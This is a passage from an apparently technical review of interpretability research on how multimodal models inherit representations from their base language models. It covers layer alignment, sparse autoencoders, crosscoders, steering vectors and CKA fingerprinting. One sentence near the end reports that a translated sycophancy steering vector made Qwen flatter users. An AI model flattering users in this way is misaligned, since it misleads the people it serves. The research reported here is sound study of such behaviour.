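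| Task | LLaVA, layers 6–16 | LLaVA, other layers | OneVision, layers 8–25 | OneVision, other layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 98.2 | 92.5 | 101.2 | 98.5 |
| Open-ended questions | 100.2 | 95.0 | 99.1 | 95.0 |
| Choosing the right caption | 101.1 | 95.1 | 100.3 | 100.5 |
| Writing captions | 98.5 | 97.1 | 98.3 | 99.0 |
| All image tasks | 98.9 | 93.7 | 100.4 | 98.0 |
| Text-only tasks | 99.4 | 91.7 | 100.0 | 100.1 |

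In LLaVA, training 11 middle layers worked better than training the other 21. This is stronger evidence than a similarity score because the researchers chose which layers to change and measured how well the model answered. Representations of images and captions could become more similar in some layers as a side effect of changes in others.

Layer position also mattered. Among blocks of eight consecutive layers, those in the early-to-middle part of both networks worked best. The middle layers' advantage tended to be larger on benchmarks that depend more on the image (rank correlation of about 0.5 across 18 benchmarks).

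The percentages make the two LLaVA runs look closer than they are. Fully tuned LLaVA-7B averages 57.6 on the image benchmarks and 27.4, almost half as much, without the image. If the percentages applied directly to the 57.6 average, the middle layers would recover about 98 per cent of what the image adds, and the other layers about 88 per cent.

Part of that gap may come from weaker text ability rather than weaker vision. Training LLaVA's outer layers also lowered its score on the text reasoning test CommonsenseQA from 60.5 to 41.9 per cent, and a model that understands questions less well will do worse on image tasks too. In OneVision, where text scores didn't suffer, the gap between the outer-layer and middle-layer runs was only 2.4 points. The outer-layer runs also updated the embedding table and the output matrix, which the middle-layer runs did not change.

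The experiment also lacks a run that trains only the connector, so it's unclear how much of the 98.9 per cent required any change to the backbone. The researchers don't report whether image and caption states agreed more closely in the models that did better, so the evidence linking agreement to performance is indirect.

### Language models that never trained on images

When the backbone is frozen, its text representations can't change. If image representations come to resemble them, training has mapped images into structure that the base model already had.

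Meta didn't update the language weights of Llama-3.2-Vision-90B when it added image input. Palacios and colleagues switched off some of the model's cross-attention layers, which bring in image features. With only those between layers 10 and 65 active, the model reached 103.5 per cent of its original performance, compared with 39.5 per cent with only the others active. A model can therefore depend on the middle layers even if its backbone hasn't adapted to images.

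Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, built a model to test this directly. They connected a frozen image encoder, CLIP, to a frozen language model, Gemma-2-2b-it, and trained only a linear connector. They then applied sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few learned feature directions. These SAEs had learned from text alone. If an image token's state *v* resembles text, the SAE should be able to rebuild it, which gives a low value of

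error = average of ‖*v* − SAE(*v*)‖²

The researchers also counted how many features each image token activated, because text activates few. Finally, they took the three strongest features for each image and asked GPT-4o whether any of the features' descriptions matched something in the picture. They used a text version of each example, which gave the same information in words, as a baseline.

All three results converged around layer 18 of 26. Before that layer, the SAEs reconstructed image tokens poorly and the feature descriptions rarely matched the picture. From that layer on, features that the language model had learned from text described the images, although its weights had never changed. However, the model scored only 39.6 per cent on GQA, a set of questions about photographs, compared with 62.0 per cent for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The two models differ in size as well as training, so freezing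 the backbone may not explain the whole gap.

The delay depended on the language model. Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, used the same frozen design and found late convergence in both Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In Llama-3.1-8B, image tokens never came to resemble text. Reconstruction error stayed high throughout the network, and few feature descriptions matched the pictures at any depth.

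They then added the SAE's reconstruction error to the connector's training objective:

total loss = error in predicting the answer text + SAE reconstruction error

With this addition, image tokens fitted the text features from the first layer in all the language models, including Llama. The training directly rewarded low reconstruction error, so the rate of matching descriptions is a more independent check. That rate roughly tripled in Gemma-2-2B with the image encoder DINOv2. Early layers can therefore hold images in a text-like form, but ordinary training does little to make the connector produce it there. This form is also not essential for good answers. The extra term improved Llama's scores on most benchmarks but slightly lowered those of Gemma-2-2B.

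Kravets and colleagues also edited image tokens with text features, for example to turn a cat into a dog in the model's description. On a scale from 0 to 2, replacements in the DINOv2 model scored 1.46 with the extra training term and 0.06 without it. With CLIP, the encoder that Venhoff and colleagues used, the term lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.18. CLIP's tokens often activate an object's feature at the wrong place in the picture. In Gemma-2-2B, the token that most strongly activated an object's feature lay on that object 20 per cent of the time with CLIP, compared with 93 per cent with DINOv2. The image encoder therefore also affects any token-by-token comparison.

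### Image tokens agree later than the final token

Palacios and colleagues find agreement in the middle layers, whereas Venhoff and colleagues find it about two-thirds of the way through. Palacios and colleagues measured the final token of the prompt and Venhoff and colleagues measured the image tokens, which can explain much of the difference. Palacios and colleagues repeated their measurement on LLaVA-7B with the average of the last 173 image tokens and the average of the caption tokens. The table gives the mean information imbalance, where lower values mean closer agreement.

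| Layers | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Early (1–5) | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Middle (6–17) | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Late (18–32) | 0.13 | 0.14 |

For the same model, datasets and measure, agreement was closest in the late layers with image tokens, but in layers 6 to 13 with the final token. Tuning still changed the middle layers most, but left the late ones almost unchanged.

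The late layers also give the clearest evidence that the model represents images using structure it already had. Before tuning, only the connector had learned from images, yet a picture's nearest neighbours in the late layers were already close to those of its caption. This is consistent with the results from the frozen Gemma models. Instruction tuning then seems to make this agreement appear in earlier layers, where the model can use it to answer the question.

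The final token can match earlier because it collects information from the image tokens instead of waiting for their own states to become text-like. Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *How Vision Becomes Language*, followed this transfer in LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B. At each layer, they averaged the image tokens into one vector and the question tokens into another, and divided the information that the two carry about the answer into four parts:

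total = shared + only in image tokens + only in question tokens + only in the combination

The share of information found only in image tokens peaked early and then declined to about 6 per cent at the last layer. The share found only in question tokens grew to about 82 per cent, with a turning point around layers 18 to 20. Blocking question tokens from attending to image tokens left more information in the image tokens alone, as expected if information moves from image tokens to question tokens.

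By the last layer, the question tokens contain relevant information from the image, and the method counts this as information in the question tokens. The 82 per cent therefore doesn't mean that the answer came mostly from the wording of the question. The figures are also estimates, because hidden states have too many dimensions for an exact calculation. Wu, Zhang and Zhou first compressed them and transformed them to follow a Gaussian distribution.

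### Early agreement hidden by an offset

Other researchers find agreement in image tokens from the very first layers, which the choice of token can't explain. Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, started from a word and searched for an image to match it. For a concept such as "Jupiter", they took the word's hidden state at one layer of Gemma 3 4B and subtracted the average over 100 other words. Then they adjusted the pixels of a grey picture to maximise

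cos(image state, word state)

where the image state is a weighted average over image tokens, after subtracting the state produced by plain grey. If another model, GPT-5, recognised the concept in the finished picture, the word's hidden state must have corresponded to its appearance.

When the researchers told it the category, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the animals, about half of the activities and about 70 per cent of the seasons at layer 1. Random guessing among the four seasons would be right 25 per cent of the time. Without the category, only animals were reliably recognisable. Recognition failed for famous people and nationalities at every layer. The researchers note that a failure may only mean that the search for an image went wrong, so their results are a lower limit on agreement.

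In a test that also used real photographs, the word "apple" was closer to pictures of apples than to pictures of oranges in the early and late layers of Gemma 3, and the reverse held for "orange". This makes it less likely that the early agreement is an artefact of the artificial images.

Subtracting the averages may explain why Wybitul and colleagues found agreement where the SAE studies found none. Suppose that the words "cat" and "dog" have the states (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and that pictures of them have the states (1, 10) and (−1, 10). The second coordinate only separates pictures from words. It is always 0 for words, so an SAE trained on text reconstructs the pictures badly. The cosine between the word "cat" and its picture is only 0.10, but it rises to 1 after subtracting the words' average from each word and the pictures' average from each picture. Image tokens can therefore lie far from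 all text and still differ from one another along the same directions as words do.

The example shows that early and late agreement can both be real, but it doesn't prove that an offset caused the conflict. Gemma 3's language model learned to process images during training, whereas Gemma 2 was frozen in the SAE studies. None of the researchers applied both tests to one model.

The measured similarity also depends on which layer's text representations are used for comparison. In *LatentLens* (2026), Krojer, Nayak and colleagues matched image tokens with the hidden states of words in context instead of with single vocabulary entries. Between 60 and 85 per cent of image tokens had an interpretable match at every layer, except in some OLMo-based models, where the share fell to about 53 per cent at the last layer. With vocabulary entries, the share was 34 to 62 per cent for models built on OLMo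 and below 20 per cent for those built on Qwen2. An image token at the first layer can therefore resemble text that the model has already processed, even when it resembles no single word in the embedding table. The image-token test in LLaVA-7B gives weaker evidence for the same conclusion. After tuning, early image states had an imbalance of 0.44 with early caption states and 0.36 with late ones.

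Using the same method on both models, Wybitul and colleagues could produce hardly any recognisable images from layers 15 and 20 of Gemma 3, but could easily produce them from the middle layers of InternVL3. Together with the contrast between Gemma 2 and Llama, this makes it unlikely that the same depth applies to all vision-language models.

### The gap at the backbone's input

A text token reaches the first layer as an embedding without context, while the vision encoder has already compared each image token with the rest of the picture. *Process then Retrieve* (Shanbhag, Mandala et al., 2026) proposes that this difference causes the gap between the modalities. On this account, early layers mainly process text, and the model retrieves the already processed visual information later.

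The researchers inspected nearest neighbours at the input of PaliGemma-3B, PaliGemma2-10B and Qwen2-VL-2B. The neighbours of words were mostly words with similar spelling, with exceptions such as "car" and "automobile" in PaliGemma2-10B. The neighbours of image tokens showed similar things. For example, a patch of blueberry was close to other blueberries. They picked the example patches by hand, so the examples illustrate the difference between words and image tokens but don't measure it.

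In their main experiment, they copied hidden states from early layers into the last few, separately for image and text positions. The table shows how much this changed the model's predictions, measured by KL divergence, where 0 means no change.

| Model | Early image states in late layers | Early text states in late layers |
|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma-3B | 0.20 | 34.2 |
| PaliGemma2-10B | 0.28 | 40.9 |
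| Qwen2-VL-2B | 0.01 | 11.4 |

Shanbhag and colleagues conclude that image tokens hardly change as they pass through the network, but their comparison between overwriting image positions and overwriting text positions is uneven. The text positions include the one that produces the answer, so overwriting them destroys what the model has computed. Overwriting image positions in the last layers matters only if text tokens still attend to them, and Palacios and colleagues found that models no longer need them there. The small effect of overwriting them may therefore mean that the image tokens are no longer used, whether or not they have changed. The updates to image tokens grew sharply in the final layers of all three models.

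High similarity between neighbouring layers is also weak evidence that image tokens stay the same, because small changes can add up over many layers. A cosine of 0.95 corresponds to a turn of 18 degrees, and five such turns in the same direction add up to about 90 degrees. In PaliGemma-3B, the cosine between an image token's states in successive layers was high in the first ten layers and later fell to about 0.91.

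To test how the input affects attention, the researchers replaced eight image tokens per picture with the embeddings of the most similar caption words. The model then attended more to those positions, and the researchers attribute this to the words requiring further processing. But word embeddings may also differ from image tokens in length and average direction, and either difference could change attention scores regardless of the token's meaning. Replacing the image tokens with unrelated words, or rescaling the caption words' embeddings to the length of the tokens they replace, would help separate these explanations. The experiments used only 100 to 200 images, and the researchers acknowledge that they didn't retrain any model to test their account.

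## Shared features and steering directions

CKA and information imbalance summarise a whole representation in one number. A probe or a steering vector depends on a single direction, which can change while the overall score stays high, as it did in the rotated copy of the four-point example. To test whether a derived model has kept its base's coordinates, researchers compare the feature directions that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learn from each model. They also take a direction from the base and check whether it has the same effect in the derived model.

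### Adapting a feature dictionary

An SAE's encoder decides how active each feature is, and its decoder adds up the feature directions in those proportions. For a hidden state *x*:

*f*ᵢ(*x*) = ReLU(*w*ᵢ·*x* + *b*ᵢ)

*x̂* = *c* + Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(*x*) *d*ᵢ

Here *w*ᵢ is the pattern that feature *i* detects, *d*ᵢ is its direction, *b*ᵢ and *c* are constants, and ReLU replaces negative values with 0. Training brings the reconstruction *x̂* close to *x* while keeping most activations at 0.

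If the SAE comes from the base model and the hidden states come from the derived model, the reconstruction error shows how well the base's dictionary still describes them. The usual measure is the fraction of variance unexplained:

FVU = Σ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² / Σ‖*x* − *x̄*‖²

where *x̄* is the average hidden state. An FVU of 0 is a perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 is no better than predicting the average every time.

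In *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to a multimodal model. They cite earlier work by Kissane and colleagues, who found that SAEs largely transfer between base models and their chat versions. Their own method, stage-wise model diffing, continues to train the base's SAE on hidden states from the derived model. Each feature keeps its place in the dictionary, so its direction before and after this training can be compared with a cosine:

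*c*ᵢ = cos(*d*ᵢ before, *d*ᵢ after)

A low cosine means that the feature rotated.

The base model was Llama 3.1 8B, and the derived model was LLaVA-MORE, which adds a CLIP image encoder to the base model. The researchers started from Llama Scope, a published set of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, and allowed 50 active features per token. They continued training the SAEs on 50,000 image-question pairs from VQAv2, a set of everyday questions about photographs. In separate runs, they trained on only the text tokens, only the image tokens, or both. A control run started from random weights.

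| Tokens used in training | Starting point | Number of tokens | Mean FVU | Highest FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Llama Scope | 3.2 million | 0.005 | 0.037 |
| Image | Llama Scope | 28.4 million | 0.037 | 0.123 |
| Both | Llama Scope | 31.6 million | 0.032 | 0.123 |
| Both | Random weights | 31.6 million | 0.050 | 0.198 |

The text figure is ten times lower than the random-start figure, but the two runs used different tokens. When both runs used both kinds of token, the error was 0.032 starting from the base's dictionary and 0.050 starting from random. Because the random-start SAE also explains 95 per cent of the variance, a low error after further training is weak evidence that the derived model inherited its features. The error before further training is more informative, and on text it started only slightly raised in the first few layers and fell almost immediately.

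Text may also have been easier to reconstruct because much of it was probably prompt wording repeated across examples. The 3.2 million text tokens come to about 64 per question, far more than a typical question about a photograph contains.

The cosines followed a similar pattern. Features adapted to text tokens stayed close to their original directions at every layer. Features adapted to image tokens rotated a great deal in early layers and much less in later ones, which fits the agreement between image tokens and text in the later layers of models with a frozen backbone. Naghashyar and colleagues therefore used the text-token SAEs for the rest of their analysis.

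However, high cosines partly reflect the method. A feature that never activates on the new data gets little or no training signal, so it keeps its old direction however the model has changed. The control run's cosines were near zero, but they would have been even if it had learned the same features, because a randomly initialised SAE orders its features arbitrarily.

The study also lacks an SAE adapted to Llama 3.1 itself on the text of the same questions. Without one, a feature could have rotated because of either the change of model or the change from Llama Scope's training text to short questions about pictures.

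### How the cut-offs produce the 5 per cent figure

Naghashyar and colleagues class about 5 per cent of the features as adapted, or more than 50,000 out of over a million across all layers. A feature had to pass two tests:

- Its cosine had to be in the lowest 25 per cent.
- Its mean squared activation while the model answered questions about images had to exceed about 0.001. The researchers call this quantity visual energy.

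The first cut-off is a percentile that a quarter of the features pass by definition, so the final share could not have exceeded 25 per cent. Some features would probably have qualified even if multimodal training had changed nothing. With a fixed cut-off, such as a cosine below 0.7, the share would have depended on the measured cosines.

The second cut-off uses visual energy, which the researchers computed on text tokens because their SAEs had adapted only to text. A feature that responds to a common question word could therefore pass without depending on the picture. Nearly half of the features had a visual energy of exactly zero, so this cut-off removed many features that were inactive.

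The researchers also varied both cut-offs. The distribution of adapted features across layers hardly changed, with most of them in the middle layers, but the total number rose smoothly as the cut-offs loosened. The data therefore show no natural boundary between adapted and unadapted features. The 5 per cent figure depends on the selection rule as much as on the model, so it is not the share of the language model that multimodal training altered.

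### Spatial features

To find out what some of the adapted features do, Naghashyar and colleagues looked for ones that were active more often on questions with spatial words, such as "left" or "behind", than on VQAv2 questions in general. They then replaced each question with a neutral request to describe where things are in the image and kept the features that still activated. This rules out features that need a particular word like "left", but not features that respond to any mention of position, because the neutral request is also about position.

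The researchers then removed individual features and measured the damage. If *v* is a feature's direction, scaled to length 1, and *y* is the hidden state of a text token, they replaced *y* with

*y* − (*y*·*v*) *v*

which leaves nothing along *v*. They didn't change the image tokens. The tests were statements about spatial relations in pictures, from a dataset called Visual Spatial Reasoning (VSR), and general yes/no questions from VQAv2. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the six features in the paper's main results. The last column shows the effect of removing random features from the same layer.

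| Relation | Layer | VSR statements | General questions | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| above | 7 | −15.5 | −0.1 | −0.9 |
| across from | 11 | −12.8 | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| below | 9 | −11.2 | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| at the right side of | 14 | −10.2 | −0.3 | −1.7 |
| left of | 12 | −9.1 | −0.4 | −1.0 |
| beside | 18 | −8.0 | −0.3 | 0.0 |

These drops are large for removing one direction out of 4,096, and they are evidence that the model uses these directions. Some test sets were small. The one for "across from" had 94 statements, so a drop of 12.8 points is 12 statements.

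The contrast with the control columns is less convincing. For each feature, the researchers chose the VSR statements that activated it most. A random feature is probably almost inactive on those statements, so removing it changes little. The chosen feature may also be almost inactive on general questions. A stricter control would remove another feature that is equally active on the same statements.

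Naghashyar and colleagues also traced the features back to the image. They replaced the image tokens at the first layer with an average image embedding and used gradients to estimate how much each attention head contributed to the resulting change in a feature. A few heads in the middle layers had high estimated contributions, and one head in layer 13 recurred across several relations.

None of these tests shows that multimodal training created the features. Llama 3.1 can already read sentences about one object being above another, and the feature that LLaVA-MORE uses for pictures may be a rotated version of one that Llama 3.1 uses for those sentences. Removing each feature's original direction from Llama 3.1 while it answers spatial questions in text would help settle this.

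### Crosscoders

A crosscoder learns one dictionary for two models at once. Lindsey and colleagues introduced it in 2024, and Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined its reliability in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. Their models were Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Both models process the same text, and each feature has a single activation *f*ⱼ but a separate direction in each model:

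*ĥ*(base) = Σⱼ *f*ⱼ *d*ⱼ(base) + constant

*ĥ*(chat) = Σⱼ *f*ⱼ *d*ⱼ(chat) + constant

If a feature helps to reconstruct only the chat model, its direction in the base should shrink to length 0. Researchers therefore classify features by the relative lengths of their two directions:

Δ = ½ × (1 + (‖*d*ⱼ(chat)‖ − ‖*d*ⱼ(base)‖) / max(‖*d*ⱼ(chat)‖, ‖*d*ⱼ(base)‖))

A value near 1 marks a feature as chat-only, a value near 0.5 as shared and a value near 0 as base-only.

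The original crosscoder keeps activations sparse by adding an L1 penalty to the reconstruction error:

penalty = λ Σⱼ *f*ⱼ (‖*d*ⱼ(base)‖ + ‖*d*ⱼ(chat)‖)

where λ sets the strength. Minder and colleagues show that this penalty can make a shared feature look chat-only in two ways.

The first is complete shrinkage. Suppose that a concept adds a vector of length 1 to the chat model's hidden state and a vector of length 0.4 to the base's. If the crosscoder gives the concept length *m* in a model where its true length is *s*, the cost is

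(*s* − *m*)² + λ*m*

The loss is lowest at *m* = *s* − λ/2, or at 0 if that is negative. With λ = 0.8, the crosscoder assigns the concept a length of 0.6 in the chat model and 0 in the base model. Δ is then exactly 1, so the concept counts as chat-only even though the base model has it at 40 per cent of its strength in the chat model.

The other is latent decoupling. A crosscoder can represent a shared concept with one shared feature, or with one chat-only feature and one base-only feature that activate together. The penalty is the same either way, because it sums the lengths of the directions regardless of how many features they belong to. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, in which the chat-only and base-only directions had a cosine similarity of 1.

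To detect both problems, they measured how strongly each chat-only feature is present in the base's real hidden states. For each feature, they found the multiplier β that minimises

Σ ‖β *f*ⱼ *d*ⱼ(chat) − *h*(base)‖²

and divided it by the corresponding multiplier for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means that the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it equally. In the example above, the ratio is 0.4, so the test finds the concept that Δ missed. Applying the same calculation separately to the crosscoder's reconstruction and to its error shows which problem is responsible. Decoupled concepts are in the reconstruction, and shrunken ones are in the error.

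At layer 13, the L1 crosscoder found 3,176 chat-only features, and most of them failed this test. BatchTopK corrects this by replacing the L1 penalty with a limit on the number of active features. It keeps only the strongest activations in each batch of text and sets the rest to zero. It doesn't directly penalize the lengths of the directions, so it doesn't shrink weak ones to zero. It also discourages decoupling, because two separate features use up more of the limit than a single shared feature. With BatchTopK, most chat-only features passed the test, and the correlations between Δ and the two versions of the ratio had magnitudes of 0.73 and 0.87.

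Minder and colleagues then checked whether the features affect behaviour. They added sets of features to the base's hidden states, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far the predictions were from the chat model's own. Adding the half of the BatchTopK features with the highest Δ closed 50 per cent of the gap over the first nine tokens measured, while adding the other half closed 6 per cent. For the L1 crosscoder, features with a high Δ closed no more of the gap than those with a lower Δ. Many chat-only features had clear meanings, such as a user's false claim or a reason to refuse a request.

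The corrected crosscoder still leaves out much of the difference between the models. Over full responses, its reconstruction error accounted for at least as much of the chat model's behaviour as its features did. It also can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that activates in different situations after chat training. That would be a serious limitation for a multimodal model, because training may connect an existing text feature to images without creating a new one. A crosscoder also needs both models to process the same input, so a comparison between a base model and its multimodal version would normally use text and miss features that only image tokens activate.

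### The opposite bias

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) describe a bias in the other direction, toward shared features, in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*. A crosscoder is trained to reduce the combined reconstruction error of both models, so a feature that helps reconstruct both tends to reduce the error more than a feature that helps with only one. In their experiments, crosscoders consistently learned model-specific concepts later in training than shared ones. These crosscoders already used BatchTopK, so correcting the L1 problem doesn't remove this bias. BatchTopK may even strengthen it, since a shared feature counts only once toward the limit on active features but helps reconstruct both models.

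They therefore divided the dictionary in advance into features for model A, for model B and for both. A feature reserved for A has no direction in B. They first tested this on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one model. The divided crosscoder recovered more of those 102 than a standard one, particularly when the dictionary was small. It also produced more false positives, including shared concepts that it labelled as specific to one model.

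The researchers also compared two unrelated models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. In the standard crosscoder, even the 500 features most biased towards Llama had an average of 11 per cent of their total length in Qwen. The divided crosscoder found a Qwen feature that controls agreement with Chinese government positions and a Llama feature for claims of American superiority. To check its features another way, the researchers fitted a linear map between the two models' hidden states and used it to transfer each feature's direction from one model to the other. A language model then judged whether steering with that direction had the same effect in both models. Features from the reserved parts of the dictionary transferred less often than the most model-specific features of the standard crosscoder.

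Here too, the researchers chose the number of model-specific features, by reserving 5 per cent of the dictionary for them. A base and a derived model probably differ much less than Llama and Qwen, and if the reserved section were too large for them, shared features would fill the excess and be mislabelled as model-specific. Any crosscoder's count of new features should therefore come with a separate test of whether the base model has them.

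### Steering a multimodal model with its base's directions

Steering tests a direction by its effects. A researcher adds a vector *v* to the hidden states at one layer, with a strength α, and observes how the output changes:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

If *v* comes from the base model and works in the derived model without conversion, the derived model's later layers still respond to *v* as expected. Gan and colleagues, who ran the earlier experiment with the colour red, also tested whether such directions could improve answers to questions about images.

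They built vectors for broad concepts, including spatial relations and counting, from about 20 sentences each. In each sentence they marked an anchor word, such as "under" or "three". In their most successful method, mean shift, they ran the sentences through the text-only model and subtracted the average hidden state of the other words from that of the anchor words. They also built vectors from SAE features and from linear probes.

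For each multimodal model, they chose the layer and strength that worked best on 500 to 600 questions from CV-Bench, a test of visual skills, then measured accuracy on 150 others. The table gives the mean-shift results in per cent. The prompting column gives the result for the best of 30 instructions to attend to the concept.

| Model and base | Task | Unsteered | Prompting | Image tokens steered | Text tokens steered | Both steered |
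|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma2-3B, from Gemma-2-2B | Relations | 76.0 | 74.0 | 78.7 | 83.3 | 81.3 |
| | Counting | 59.3 | 60.7 | 62.0 | 60.0 | 62.0 |
| PaliGemma2-10B, from Gemma-2-9B | Relations | 79.3 | 77.3 | 78.7 | 83.3 | 83.3 |
| | Counting | 63.3 | 62.7 | 64.7 | 64.0 | 63.3 |
| Idefics3-8B, from Llama-3.1-8B | Relations | 73.3 | 75.3 | 76.7 | 80.0 | 80.7 |
| | Counting | 59.3 | 59.3 | 60.7 | 60.0 | 60.7 |

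Each of the 150 questions is worth about 0.7 points, so the largest gain, 7.3 points, is 11 answers. Most of the counting gains are one or two answers.

Gains were larger on five other datasets, for which the researchers kept the layer and strength from CV-Bench. They used a small sample of each dataset only to decide which tokens to steer. Averaged over the three models, accuracy rose by 7.6 points with mean shift, 6.0 with SAE features, 3.9 with probes and 1.0 with prompting. The most striking gain was for Idefics3 on CLEVR, a test of counting objects in computer-generated scenes. The model's accuracy rose from 59.8 to 94.0 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of 29 to 39 points for the gain.

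That gain is too large to be chance, but it may not come from better counting. Without steering, Idefics3 did better on Super-CLEVR, a harder version of the same task, than on CLEVR. Something other than difficulty apparently lowered its CLEVR score, perhaps the way it gave its answers, and steering may have corrected that.

The main weakness is that Gan and colleagues report no results for random vectors of the same length as the steering vectors, although they compared steering with prompting and with the unsteered model. Searching over layers and strengths could also find a setting where an unrelated vector helps. A vector for attributes such as colour improved PaliGemma2-3B's answers about spatial relations, so the benefit doesn't always depend on the intended concept. The colour experiments show a more specific effect, because the answers moved towards the colour the researchers had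 chosen.

### Text directions applied to image tokens

The gains on spatial relations came mostly from steering text tokens. Steering only the image tokens raised scores by 2.7 and 3.3 points in two models and lowered them by 0.7 in the third. A vector from the base model may therefore still work on the derived model's text tokens but have less effect on its image tokens.

Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) found a sharper contrast in *Line of Sight*. They tried to make LLaVA-NeXT 7B, a model built on Vicuna, describe an image as if it showed something else, such as a pizza in place of hay bales. When they computed the vector from images, by subtracting the average image-token state of one class from that of another, it worked. Two kinds of text-derived vector did no better than random ones:

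- the difference between the two class names in the matrix that converts hidden states into word scores
- the difference between the hidden states of the two class names at the layer where they steered

Both text vectors came from LLaVA-NeXT itself, so the failure concerns the relation between words and images within one set of weights and can't be due to drift between the base and the derived model. Rajaram and colleagues suggest that by the time a text direction fits the image tokens, the model may no longer be using them. Image tokens come to resemble text only in later layers, but setting all of them to zero after layer 12 had almost no effect on the coherence of the model's descriptions.

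The text vectors were also weaker because each came from bare class names, whereas the image vectors were averages over many pictures, and Gan and colleagues averaged over sentences. However, when Rajaram and colleagues trained their own SAEs on images and captions together, they found features that respond to both. The share of such features, as judged by human raters, grew with depth. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) also reports overlapping image and text features in LLaVA-1.5, but describes this evidence as preliminary.

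Transfer is much stronger in some models that generate images as well as text. In *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) tested UniAR, Emu3.5 and Liquid, which produce both kinds of token with the same weights. They made vectors for eight concepts from 100 pairs of sentences or 100 pairs of edited images that differed only in the concept, such as a happy and a sad person. They then compared each vector's effect in the other modality with that of a vector made there:

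recovery = effect of the transferred vector / effect of the native vector

In UniAR's middle layers, recovery averaged 84 per cent for text vectors applied to images and 74 per cent for image vectors applied to text. Across all models and layers, the happiness vector transferred well in both directions, at 95 per cent. The size vector worked from text to images but reached only 32 per cent from images to text.

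These experiments show how to interpret a steering result, although they don't compare a base with a derived model. In Emu3.5, the text and image vectors for most concepts had a cosine close to zero, yet the text vectors steered images slightly better than the native ones did. Part of the reason is that the native vectors were weak, which inflates the ratio. A low cosine also doesn't prevent transfer. If a vector has a cosine of 0.1 with the direction that controls the output, adding it at ten times the strength moves the hidden state as far along that direction as adding the direction itself would, but also moves it far in other directions. Transferred vectors did tolerate larger strengths, and recovery compares each vector over its own range of strengths.

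The left–right vector almost never transferred between modalities, with a recovery of 8 per cent in one direction and 1 per cent in the other. But in most cases it had little effect even in its own modality, so its failure to transfer does not show whether the modalities share the concept.

Zeng and colleagues also found that images and text stay far apart in UniAR's middle layers. The average image for happiness was over ten times as far from the average sentence for happiness as from the average image for sadness. The happy–sad directions for images and text still had a cosine of 0.47, while random directions stay within about 0.03 of zero. This resembles the earlier cat-and-dog example, in which an offset separated pictures from words.

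### What a steering test can establish

If a steering vector from the base model changes the derived model's output in the intended way, and random vectors of the same length do not, then the derived model's later layers respond to that direction for that concept, at the layer and on the tokens tested. This is causal evidence of coordinate alignment, which CKA can't provide. It doesn't show that other directions have survived, or that the derived model uses this one without steering.

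To show that two models share axes, a steering vector also has to work in both without conversion. Jiralerspong and Bricken took vectors for traits such as sycophancy from Llama, translated them through their crosscoder's shared features, and used them to steer Qwen. The translated sycophancy vector made Qwen flatter users much as the original did in Llama, although neither model came from the other. Steering that works after translation therefore shows that two models have corresponding features, but not that they share axes.

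A steering vector can fail to transfer for several reasons, none of which shows that the derived model has lost the concept. The vector may never have worked in the base, or the researcher may have picked the wrong layer or strength. The model may have stopped using the steered tokens by that layer. The derived model may also have rotated the direction, in which case it still has the concept and a short refit would recover the direction. Only this last explanation involves a change in coordinates.

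Four measurements on the same concept would distinguish most of these cases. A researcher could steer the base model with its own vector, steer the derived model on text with the base's vector, steer the derived model on text with its own vector, and repeat both derived-model tests with random vectors of equal length. If the base's vector fails where the derived model's own vector succeeds, the direction has moved. If both fail, the researcher can't tell whether it has moved. Repeating the procedure on image tokens would show whether a direction that still works on text also works on images.

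## Whether agreement comes from inheritance or from convergence

A derived model may represent text as its base does because it started from the base's weights (inheritance) or because any well-trained model would develop similar representations (convergence). If convergence explains the agreement, an unrelated well-trained model would match the base about as well, and we could learn little from a high similarity score about what the derived model kept from the base.

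The argument from agreement to common origin has three premises:

1. The score reflects real structure in both models' representations.
2. Models with a common origin score higher than models without one.
3. Nothing except shared weights explains the difference.

### Identifying descendants by CKA

The best-known support for the argument comes from model fingerprinting, which tries to recognise a copied model after someone has altered it. Some developers have presented modified versions of other people's models as their own. To detect this, *REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares a suspect model's hidden states with those of its possible source. It uses ordinary linear CKA on 200 samples from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly.

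Models derived from Llama-2-7B had an average CKA of 0.96 with it, while unrelated models, such as Mistral-7B and Baichuan-2-7B, averaged 0.24. CKA is suited to identifying derived models because reordering a model's dimensions doesn't lower the score, and it still works if pruning has removed some of them.

An earlier experiment in the same paper tested whether models share coordinate axes. The researchers trained a classifier on Llama-2-7B's layer-18 hidden states to distinguish true answers from false ones, then applied it to other models without refitting. It was right about 80 per cent of the time on fine-tuned descendants but only about 50 per cent, no better than guessing, on unrelated models. This is better evidence of common origin than CKA, because there is no reason for separately trained models to share axes. The researchers abandoned the classifier because reordering or removing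 dimensions breaks it. Two models may therefore still be related even if a classifier fails to transfer between them.

### How the inputs change the score

The gap between 0.96 and 0.24 would strongly support the argument if it held for other inputs and models. *SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) repeated the CKA comparison between Llama-2-7B and seven unrelated models on five datasets, with 200 samples from each.

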